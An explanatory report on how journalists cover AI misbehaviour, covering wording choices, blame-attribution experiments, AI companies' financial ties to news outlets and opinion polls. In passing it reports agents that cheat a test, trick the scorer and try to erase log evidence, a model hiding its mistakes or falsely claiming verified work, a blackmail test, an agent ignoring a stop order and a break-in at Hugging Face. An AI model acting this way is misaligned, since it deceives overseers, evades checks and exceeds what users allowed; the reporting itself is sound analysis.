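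Dean Ball of OpenAI went further, saying that AIs "clearly" think and understand. He argued that a definition of thinking is wrong if it excludes systems that can independently solve Millennium Problems (seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize). Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style guide should make such confident claims about metaphysics. These are reasonable objections to half of the AP's sentence. Solving hard problems is good evidence of thinking in a functional sense, meaning that the system does what thinking does, but it isn't evidence that the system feels anything. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend judging each capacity separately for this reason. The AP put four verbs in one sentence, although the evidence for "understand" is much stronger than for "feel".

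All three objectors work for companies that can charge more for a machine that understands than for one that predicts text, and Landymore was right to name their employers. But a person's employer is not a very good guide to their views. Hurley found that the laboratories were divided and that Shevlin's colleague Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to stop describing agents as "self-sacrificing". At OpenAI, Altman calls the technology a tool, while a researcher known as Roon thinks picturing "guys living in computers" will prepare people better for the future. Calling a model a tool can also suit a company, because people tend to blame whoever was using the tool. OpenAI made that argument in the Raine case.

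### One sentence, three ways

Patel describes one episode that shows what is at stake in the choice of words. During the hacking test, some agents worked out the secret codes by a method that their instructions ruled out. They expected a checker to notice, so they looked for ways to remove the evidence from their records. A reporter could describe this in at least three ways:

| Wording | Sentence |
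|---|---|
| Human terms | The agents cheated on OpenAI's test, panicked about getting caught and conspired to destroy the evidence. |
| Purely mechanical | Copies of an OpenAI model generated text and commands, some of which became input for other copies, and some of which concerned changes to log files. |
| Functional | Agents in an OpenAI test got answers by a method their instructions ruled out, then exchanged messages about how to remove the traces before scoring. |

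The first sentence is short and memorable. Readers will understand at once that the agents were working against their testers, the most important fact about the episode. But "panicked" implies a feeling for which there is no evidence, and "conspired" suggests human plotters with lasting loyalties.

The mechanical sentence avoids any claim about minds, but readers couldn't tell from it that anything had gone wrong. It would be equally true of agents tidying up log files as part of their job.

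The functional version is usually the best choice for a news story because it describes what the agents did and what their actions were directed at, and someone with the records could check every part of it. It is longer and duller than the first, and some readers will still imagine the agents as scheming people. To cover OpenAI's part in the episode, a reporter could add to either this version or the one in human terms that OpenAI's grader wasn't checking for cheating at all.

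Reporters can justify writing that a model "lied" only when there is evidence that it had the correct information and generated text to hide it. The notes in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to itself to conceal mistakes come fairly close to meeting that test, while a wrong date in a chatbot's answer doesn't. Often the facts are damaging enough without the word, as when Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed to have verified its work end to end.

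"Wanted" can usually become "tried to". "Claude wanted to survive", for example, claims more about the blackmail test than Anthropic itself could establish.

"Went rogue" is the least informative of the three. Navaroli mocks it by asking whether a child who works out a hotel's wi-fi password has gone "wild" or escaped containment. The comparison is a little awkward, because Navaroli credits the child's success to a "ton of motivation", which the AP says machines lack. A better objection is that "rogue" covers cases that have little in common, such as the agent that kept deleting emails after being told to stop and the barely supervised one that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Readers need to know which limit the agent broke, who set it and whether anyone was trying to enforce it.

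### Do readers blame the machine?

The claim that human terms shift blame away from companies is about how readers react, so researchers can test it. Two experiments from 2026 come close to testing it, but both leave out the important step.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) describes five online studies of British and American adults. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI both helped cause bank accounts to be hacked, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. In the first study, all 50 participants read the same story, in which a user told an AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

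The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

These differences are large, but they don't show that wording shifts blame. Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's autonomy, so the three groups read about different events, not different descriptions of the same event. The user's conduct changed too, from ordering a crime in the first story to only asking for money in the second, so it is unsurprising that people blamed the user less. The result would support the critics' claim if a phrase such as "went rogue" made readers think an AI had acted more independently than it did. That is plausible, but Carro and Lagnado didn't test it.

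The fourth study, with about 160 people, is more relevant to companies because it added the developer. In one story, the developer found before release that its AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, the developer skipped the security tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both. Adding the developer reduced the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. People could evidently hold both a machine and its maker responsible, which is evidence that blaming the machine doesn't fully shield the maker. But the researchers had told participants exactly what the developer did wrong and then asked about it, whereas a headline like "Grok issues apology" doesn't tell readers what the developer did.

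The last study comes closest to testing the effect of description. Carro and Lagnado retold the story with the AI divided into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the hacking, participants gave the user an average blame of 28, compared with 50 in the earlier version. More technical detail about the machine went with less blame for the human, the opposite of what critics of describing AI in human terms would hope for. But the two versions came from separate studies with different participants, and people may blame each party less when a story has more of them.

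*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans in November to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. For each story, they divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that had deployed it. Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants did so far more often in the two stories where the company had contributed to the harm.

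The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked for new figures. Three participants had first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, raising the deployer's share to 55%. Another scaled up the other three shares proportionally, to about 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and gave the victim 25% and the user 45%.

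In 73% of the 97 cases in which someone had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received part of the AI's share of the blame. That figure includes people who only raised all the remaining shares in proportion. In 27% of cases, the victim or user received more blame than a proportional increase would have given them. The 27% figure is better evidence that people were actively moving blame away from the company, and it is still high enough to matter to somebody seeking compensation.

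Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording either, but they asked participants how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves and feel pleasure or pain. If seeing a mind in a machine leads people to blame it, those who gave higher ratings should have assigned the AI more fault. The correlations with fault were only 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, and neither was clearly different from zero. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, but it is limited because two-thirds of participants gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about feelings, which leaves little variation to study. Also, someone who sees no mind in their own chatbot may still react to a headline about a scheming one.

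A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give people one incident in the three wordings above, mention the developer's mistake in half the copies of each, and ask everyone to rate the blame. Until then, existing experiments give reporters more reason to state what the company did than to worry about every verb.

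## How far does the coverage depend on AI companies?

Reporters covering AI companies rely on them for facts that nobody else has, a problem called source dependence, and many of the reporters' employers also take the companies' money. Either problem can occur without the other. A newspaper that has never taken money from OpenAI still has to ask it what its agents did, and a show that OpenAI owns could report an incident from a victim's records. Source dependence has visibly shaped stories about misbehaviour, but there is much less evidence that money has.

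### Who disclosed first?

The table covers eight stories from earlier sections, picked for variety, so the proportions mean little.

| Story | Who disclosed it first | Delay | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Users | One to three days | Anyone could see the flattery, but only OpenAI could examine the cause |
| Claude Opus 4's blackmail, May 2025 | Anthropic, in its system card | Published at launch | Outsiders could rerun the later 16-model version, because Anthropic released the code |
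| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim | Three days after the attack ended | METR and Redwood Research, on OpenAI's premises |
| Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project, July 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | Weeks | Anthropic also assessed it, but it made the model |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, September 2026 | Outside researchers | Unclear | Anyone with the site's edit history |
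| OpenAI's six cases, September 2026 | OpenAI | Up to 11 months | Nobody outside the company on the day |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal*, which interviewed an OpenAI executive | Unclear | Nobody outside the company on the day |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Anthropic | About two months | The police, who had received it |

Outsiders were first to report misbehaviour when it appeared somewhere they could see it, such as a chat window or a victim's servers. But they also had to recognise it. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their system, marked as spam, but apparently didn't know that an AI had sent it. Two of OpenAI's six cases were uploads to public websites, and nobody outside the company seems to have noticed them. When outsiders don't see or recognise an incident, the public learns about it only if the company discloses it.

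### What a company controls on the day

The first week of the Hugging Face story shows how heavily coverage can depend on one withheld fact. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end", but not whose system it was. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as one of the first documented cyberattacks led by an AI agent and a step beyond hacking in which AI only assists. With the attacker unknown, it was sensible to report this as a security story. The next day OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, and the story became about whether a leading developer could contain its models.

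OpenAI also had the logs, the records of what the agents had written and done. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported what experts wanted to learn from them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to a rival, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking or its subagents had drifted from its aims. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models involved had colluded. The answers affect the framing, because a developer might respond to a drifting subagent by looking for a fault in how agents delegate work, while collusion between models would be a more general warning. However diligent they were, reporters couldn't answer either question without the logs.

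Forlini also quoted a security company's list of things OpenAI hadn't disclosed, including whether the agents had altered the public models that developers download. Hugging Face, the victim, had written eight days earlier that it had found no evidence of such tampering, so on that point its account was more useful than another request to OpenAI.

OpenAI could also choose when to explain itself. It promised a technical report after its review but gave no date, and at a round table with journalists on 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions because the company was still investigating. That is a fair reason to hold back, but newsletters and newspapers had to publish something, so the first explanation reached readers weeks before anyone outside the company could check it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's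 account that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a test. METR later found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how interviews and vocabulary can affect the coverage. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model's planned October release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

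The newspaper had the story before OpenAI announced anything, so an employee may have tipped it off. OpenAI may also have offered it the story, since Zeff's description of the faults comes from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. A leak would have told the public something OpenAI preferred to keep quiet, whereas an arranged exclusive would have let the company pick the reporter, the day and the spokesperson. Either way, the public would be relying on OpenAI's description of a model that outsiders couldn't try.

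OpenAI called the second fault "scope authorization", a dry term for whether software stays within what the user has allowed. Zeff explained it in plain words and called the decision one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry down. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also reported the deception and the unrequested actions, but its headline used the company's own mild phrase. Someone who read only that headline could have thought the model narrowly missed a target, and would not have learned that it misled its users.

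### What outside investigators add

In late July, according to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. It wanted investigators to ask what "motives" had driven the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. A month later, METR had done one such investigation itself. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, who had posted the list of questions, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

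The resulting account was much more detailed than anything a reporter could have written in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, agents had found a method of cheating that worked on every task in the hacking test. Many agents then spent days developing ways to trick the scorer into accepting the cheats, so it is hard to dismiss the attack as a single agent's blunder.

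The investigators still depended on OpenAI for access. The company set the period they examined, 7 to 13 July, and could redact their report. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That is reassuring about that week, but it doesn't show what agents did in other weeks. Other researchers exposed the wiki incident soon afterwards.

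A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of setting extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, imposed by law if necessary. As the comparison shows, the main weakness is that a company can decide whether to invite investigators at all. But METR still corrected OpenAI's account of the motive with six days of restricted access, so the investigation was not merely public relations.

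Reporters can sometimes get independent evidence without access to the company, as the wiki and Philadelphia cases show, but only for incidents that leave traces outside the company. Everyone had to rely on OpenAI for the notes in which GPT-5.6 Sol told itself to hide mistakes.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

The most direct financial tie between an AI company and the daily AI news media is OpenAI's ownership of *TBPN*, a talk show that is live for three hours every weekday. OpenAI bought it on 2 April 2026 and didn't disclose the price, but Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) mentions reports that it was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. That is a high price for a show that had about 70,000 viewers an episode and $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk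 show TBPN* reports that the advertising business was to wind down, so OpenAI evidently didn't buy the show for that revenue.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, explained the company's acquisition of the show *TBPN* in a message to staff (Simo, 2026, *OpenAI acquires TBPN*). She wrote that the standard communications playbook didn't suit OpenAI and that the company had a responsibility to help create "a real, constructive conversation" about AI. She promised that *TBPN* would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, which she said the purchase agreement explicitly protected. She also wrote that the show would report to Chris Lehane, and that OpenAI would use the team's talent for marketing and communications outside the show.

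Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and runs its political work. The newsletter Memorandum notes that he fought housing regulations for Airbnb and helped build Fairshake, a campaign group that spent heavily against candidates it considered hostile to cryptocurrency. Memorandum considers the show's placement in his department more informative than the promises.

The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argues that the promises contradict each other, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff, however much freedom it grants at first. This is slightly overstated, since plenty of newspapers have owners with other businesses, and editors can cite a written guarantee in a dispute. But newspaper owners don't usually ask their journalists to help market those businesses, while the hosts of *TBPN* have a second job in which they are supposed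 to make OpenAI look good.

The hosts and OpenAI played down the problem. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company. The host John Coogan said they could say whatever they wanted because they were live and didn't need anyone's approval. Broadcasting live makes it hard for an executive to edit what a host says, but a host who worries about the next contract could still hold back. Coogan also said that Altman had invested in his first company and that they had known each other for about 13 years, so the conflict of interest predates the sale.

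Defector's *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In-House At OpenAI* concluded, more cynically, that nothing would have to change because the show had always been "indistinguishable from marketing". If so, the sale did little damage, and anyone who compared the show before and after it would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the show was independent.

### Grants, licences and advertisements

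OpenAI also gives money to newsrooms it doesn't own. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, counted $25 million in cash to American newsrooms over the past few years. That was many times what Microsoft or Google had given in grants, and Anthropic had made no comparable gifts. The count covers OpenAI's own fund and money passed on by two charities, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. It leaves out some significant one-off gifts, so the true total is higher. Tofel disclosed that both charities were occasional consulting clients, which if anything makes his warnings about the funding more credible.

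Most of this money seems to be for newsrooms to use AI, not to cover it. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024) reported that the *Seattle Times* would use AI to help sell advertising and that the *Minnesota Star Tribune* would experiment with summaries. Such funding makes direct interference with a story about misbehaviour less likely. But Tofel suspects that OpenAI regards the grants as marketing that might encourage newsrooms to use its products and perhaps weaken support for regulation and taxes.

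The sums may be important to a newsroom, but they are trivial to OpenAI. The $25 million is about 0.02% of the $122 billion it raised in a single funding round in 2026. Tofel has often seen editors resist funders and trusts them to do it again, but thinks larger gifts make it more tempting not to offend the giver. Tofel therefore thinks editors should spend an amount comparable to the gifts on holding AI companies to account.

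Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price* reports that in October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 American non-profits, 29 of them journalistic organisations. Adding this newer figure to Tofel's $25 million would overstate the total for journalism, because most of the money went to other kinds of charity and the two figures probably overlap.

Licences can bring in far more than grants. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reports that News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed to let Meta use its content for up to $50 million a year. That maximum is twice what Tofel counts for all of OpenAI's newsroom grants. News Corp also has a deal with OpenAI, while *The New York Times* leads about a dozen legal claims against OpenAI. A publisher can also take one AI company's money while suing another. Columbia Journalism Review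 found cases where a publisher had sued a company that had previously given it money.

Axios has perhaps the closest arrangement with an AI company of any outlet that regularly covers misbehaviour. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI* describes a three-year deal in which OpenAI pays to start 13 local newsletters and gives staff free use of its tools. In return, OpenAI can train its models on Axios's free articles. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive, said that if a payment seems fair, "you say yes". Critics called the deal a devil's bargain that lets a company with an ailing reputation choose which local newsrooms survive.

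Advertising is the main business of the digest newsletters, whose readers often buy AI products for their employers. TLDR tells advertisers they can reach "AI buyers" through its newsletter. The advertisement below The Rundown's story on the Hugging Face break-in was for software that controls AI agents. A frightening story helps sell that software, while a company selling the agents would prefer a reassuring one, so money from AI companies does not always push coverage towards reassurance.

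Four months after OpenAI bought *TBPN*, the notes for an episode called *More Details on OpenAI-Hugging Face, SpaceX SPV Investors Get Rugged* still listed sponsors, despite the plan to close the show's advertising business. The sponsors included Cisco and CrowdStrike, which sell protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI had reason to want the break-in forgotten, while some of the show's sponsors could gain from the fear it caused.

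### Money from the AI safety movement

People who worry about AI also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, has mostly paid for early-career reporters to spend several months in newsrooms such as *Time*, Bloomberg and NBC News. In October 2026 it promised a much larger sum, $10 million, to newsrooms and other projects by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported the plan and described the center as close to the AI safety movement.

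The first two grants announced went to projects involving the American public broadcaster NPR. *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, received $480,000, and NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000. Roose and Newton previously hosted the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*. Their new show was to be free and come out twice a week, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

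Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up to give away their fortune. It has funded a great deal of work on AI risk. Tarbell has received about as much as Tofel says OpenAI has given to American newsrooms, and unlike most of OpenAI's grants, Tarbell's money is specifically for reporting on AI.

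Tarbell says it has one firewall between its donors and its own work, and another between itself and the newsrooms. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, adds that Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said that Tarbell had worked with Newton's newsletter, *Platformer*, without interfering in editorial decisions. His account is useful, but his show had just received nearly half a million dollars. The website Creative Writing News had listed Newton as a judge for an earlier Tarbell grant. There is no indication that Newton had any say in the award to his own show, but his connection to Tarbell is closer than an ordinary grant recipient's.

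The best-known dispute began with an NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the story's author. The Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks and helps fund Tarbell, appeared in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings".

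According to Tani, OpenAI didn't object to the reporting itself, so its complaint is no reason to doubt it. But OpenAI was right to raise the connection, which readers should have known about from the start. The institute is a small donor, at $150,000 or about 0.6% of Tarbell's total on Manifund's figures. Coefficient Giving would be a more serious concern, partly because Tani describes it as having ties to Anthropic. If Tarbell's money distorted coverage, the coverage might favour one AI company over another instead of making all of them look dangerous.

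Other critics go further. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* argues that big donors gain structural advantages, even though the fellows' stories go through the usual checks. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks the whole enterprise as a billionaire's "fear factory" and dwells on Moskovitz's donations to Democrats, which don't help anyone judge whether a particular article is accurate. Tani was more moderate, arguing that fellows had produced real scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but that editors should think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on the subject they cover. Semafor, where Tani works, had briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

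### Has the money changed the coverage?

A conflict of interest exists when someone has a reason to slant a story, whether or not they do. To demonstrate influence, a researcher has to show that the coverage would have been different without the money. The conflicts described above are mostly well documented, but there is little direct evidence that they have influenced stories about misbehaviour.

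Nobody appears to have compared *TBPN*'s coverage before and after the sale. The show did cover its owner's worst incident. In early August, TBPN (2026) listed "OpenAI Details Hugging Face Incident" as the first topic of an episode and spent nearly nine minutes on it, though the chapter title doesn't show whether the hosts asked hard questions. TBPN's notes for an episode on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI described the case as feeling "less like a traditional trial and more like theater". A host with no stake in OpenAI could easily have made the same remark, so it is weak evidence that the show was belittling a case against its owner.

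A comparison of *TBPN*'s coverage before and after the sale would need more than a count of OpenAI stories, because the incidents of summer 2026 were worse than earlier ones and deserved more time. Researchers could use the show's coverage of rivals' incidents as a benchmark. Suppose the average time per incident fell from 12 minutes to 6 for OpenAI after the sale, and from 10 to 9 for other companies. The sale might then account for 5 minutes of OpenAI's 6-minute drop. Researchers would still have to match incidents by seriousness and judge the tone of what the hosts said. They could also check whether executives from rival companies still appear on the show, which Axios doubted at the time of the sale.

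Licensed and unlicensed newspapers are harder to compare. Publishers choose whether to sign, and those that already like AI may be more willing to, so friendlier coverage in licensed newspapers may not be an effect of the licence. The unlicensed group isn't neutral either, because it includes publishers in court against AI companies. USA Today Co. sued OpenAI in October 2026 for more than $250 million, ten times what Tofel counted in grants. A newspaper with that much at stake has a financial reason to publish damaging stories about OpenAI, although nobody has shown that any did.

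A few examples count against the claim that an AI company can buy silence. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the Astra story although its owner has a deal with OpenAI. Axios, which OpenAI pays, did some of the most probing reporting on the company's six cases. But these examples can't rule out less visible influence, such as an editor deciding against a second follow-up.

Conflicts of interest can also come from people's jobs. One of TLDR AI's editors works at Anthropic, and the issue that covered the Hugging Face break-in led with a new Anthropic model. A major model launch would probably have led the newsletter anyway, and an editor who wanted to hurt a rival would hardly have put OpenAI's break-in so far down the page.

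Funders' influence may be greatest over which subjects get covered. Tarbell's list of priorities includes "incident reporting" and accountability reporting on leading AI companies, along with more hopeful subjects such as AI's "transformative potential". If the grants work as intended, they will lead to more stories about misbehaviour, even if Tarbell never sees a draft. A firewall can protect how a reporter frames a story, but a funder still helps set the agenda by choosing which subjects to pay for. OpenAI's deal with Axios similarly affects which places get a local newsletter, though it has much less to do with misbehaviour.

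This kind of influence isn't necessarily bad for readers. Newsrooms have lacked the staff to follow up on incidents, and a well-funded team might have found the wiki posts sooner. But readers can allow for the funder's interests only if they know who the funder is. Tofel advises newsrooms that build AI tools with such money to name the AI company it came from as well as the charity that passed it on. The same rule would suit stories about misbehaviour, since a reader told only that "the Tarbell Center" supported an article wouldn't learn about Coefficient Giving.

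## Does coverage of misbehaviour change what the public believes?

In September 2026, after a summer of stories about agents breaking out of their limits, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI. But where pollsters had asked the same question before, much of the worry predated those stories. Experiments are a better test of whether news changes minds. The few relevant ones suggest that a single article has little effect on general attitudes, but that learning of one AI's misconduct can clearly lower people's opinion of AI systems as a whole.

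### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Several polls came out soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. The article's title overstates these results, because people can see a moderate chance of disaster without being terrified, and "now" implies a change, but the article gives no earlier figure.

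According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI's development, not stop it.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Fortune ran the same story as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), with a headline that mentioned human control but not workers. This made a poll about several worries look more like a poll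 about losing control of AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports the highest figure, with 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. This is a little surprising after a summer in which the biggest stories were about agents doing things nobody had asked for. However, people who feared both had to choose one, so more than 33% may worry about agents.

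The share of people who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on the question. At the end of May, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Quinnipiac's figure of 73% four months later measured concern about a potential threat, so the difference between the two polls doesn't show that fear rose. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably call it unlikely and still be very concerned.

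Polls on support for a pause are similarly hard to compare. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that just under two-thirds backed a pause in developing advanced AI. In Politico's poll a year later, 48% did. Differences in wording are a much more likely explanation for the gap than a year of alarming news making a pause less popular.

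News stories can also influence the wording of poll questions. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) included a question about whether people could use AI dangerously in the next few years, with developing weapons of mass destruction "or blackmailing users" as examples. The poll was conducted in September 2025, a few months after the headlines about Claude, which probably inspired the second example. 63% of the adults surveyed answered yes, but they may have been thinking mainly of the weapons. The wording also presented the model's misbehaviour as misuse by people, although nobody had asked Claude to blackmail anyone.

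### Was the worry new?

To measure a change, a pollster has to repeat a question in the same words. Quinnipiac did this in March 2026. Its earlier results appear in that month's release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in a set of trends from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) has a series that goes back to 2023. YouGov first asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, and later results appear on the business site MarketingProfs and the reference site Longterm Wiki.

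| Opinion | Pollster | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is likely to reduce the number of jobs | Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac | 69% (April 2025), 74% (March 2026) |
| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests | Quinnipiac | 37% (April 2025), 47% (March 2026) |
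| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| I am very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |

The first row is the most useful because it covers the months before and after the break-in at Hugging Face. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026, then fell by two points over the next six months, which included the worst incidents.

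Part of any change between two polls is due to chance, because each poll questions different people. Suppose two polls each question a simple random sample of 1,500 people, and about half give a certain answer both times. Each result has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500. The variance of the change is the sum of the two, so the standard error of the change is √(2 × 0.25 / 1,500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If opinion hadn't changed, two such polls would differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.6 points, about 95% of the time.

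Real polls are less precise because pollsters give some people's answers more weight to make the sample resemble the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, which means the variance was 67% higher than in a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so the 3.6 points would become 3.6 × √1.67, or about 4.6. The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people also had a wider margin, at 2.9 points compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of that size.

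For polls of about this size, Quinnipiac's two-point fall is well within the margin of error, while the earlier 11-point rise is well outside it. By this measure, then, people became more negative about AI mostly before the summer of 2026. This is an imperfect measure of reactions to the agent incidents, because someone could be horrified by the attack on Hugging Face and still think AI does more good than harm in their own daily life.

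Opinion about the pace of AI also seems to have formed earlier. In February 2026, 63% of respondents told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), almost the same as the AP-NORC figure in September. The two questions differed slightly, and 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure. But 71% gave this answer to a similar YouGov (2026) question in early May, so most people already thought AI was moving too fast before they could have heard of the break-in.

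The best evidence that misbehaviour stories affect public belief comes from YouGov's question about extinction. Concern rose by six points between March and June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update and Anthropic published the blackmail test. If YouGov's samples were about as large as in late 2024, when it questioned 1,110 adults, the margin of error on the change, after weighting, would be about five points, so the rise is probably real. However, it only returned concern to its level of November 2023, long before either story. Gallup's figures also fell after 2023 and then recovered. Concern about AI can evidently rise and fall by several points without a famous case of a model misbehaving.

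### Why a rise after heavy coverage isn't proof

Even a clear rise in September wouldn't show that the coverage caused it. Leaders of the largest AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. Fear of losing jobs to AI had been growing since at least 2025, and in a CBS News (2026) poll in May, most adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned the robots in the 1984 film *Terminator*. A pollster who recorded only that he was worried could easily have attributed his worry to the summer's news.

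YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026 after a week of warnings. Those warnings came from prominent people as well as from reporters' findings about agents, so here too we can't attribute the increase to the reporting alone.

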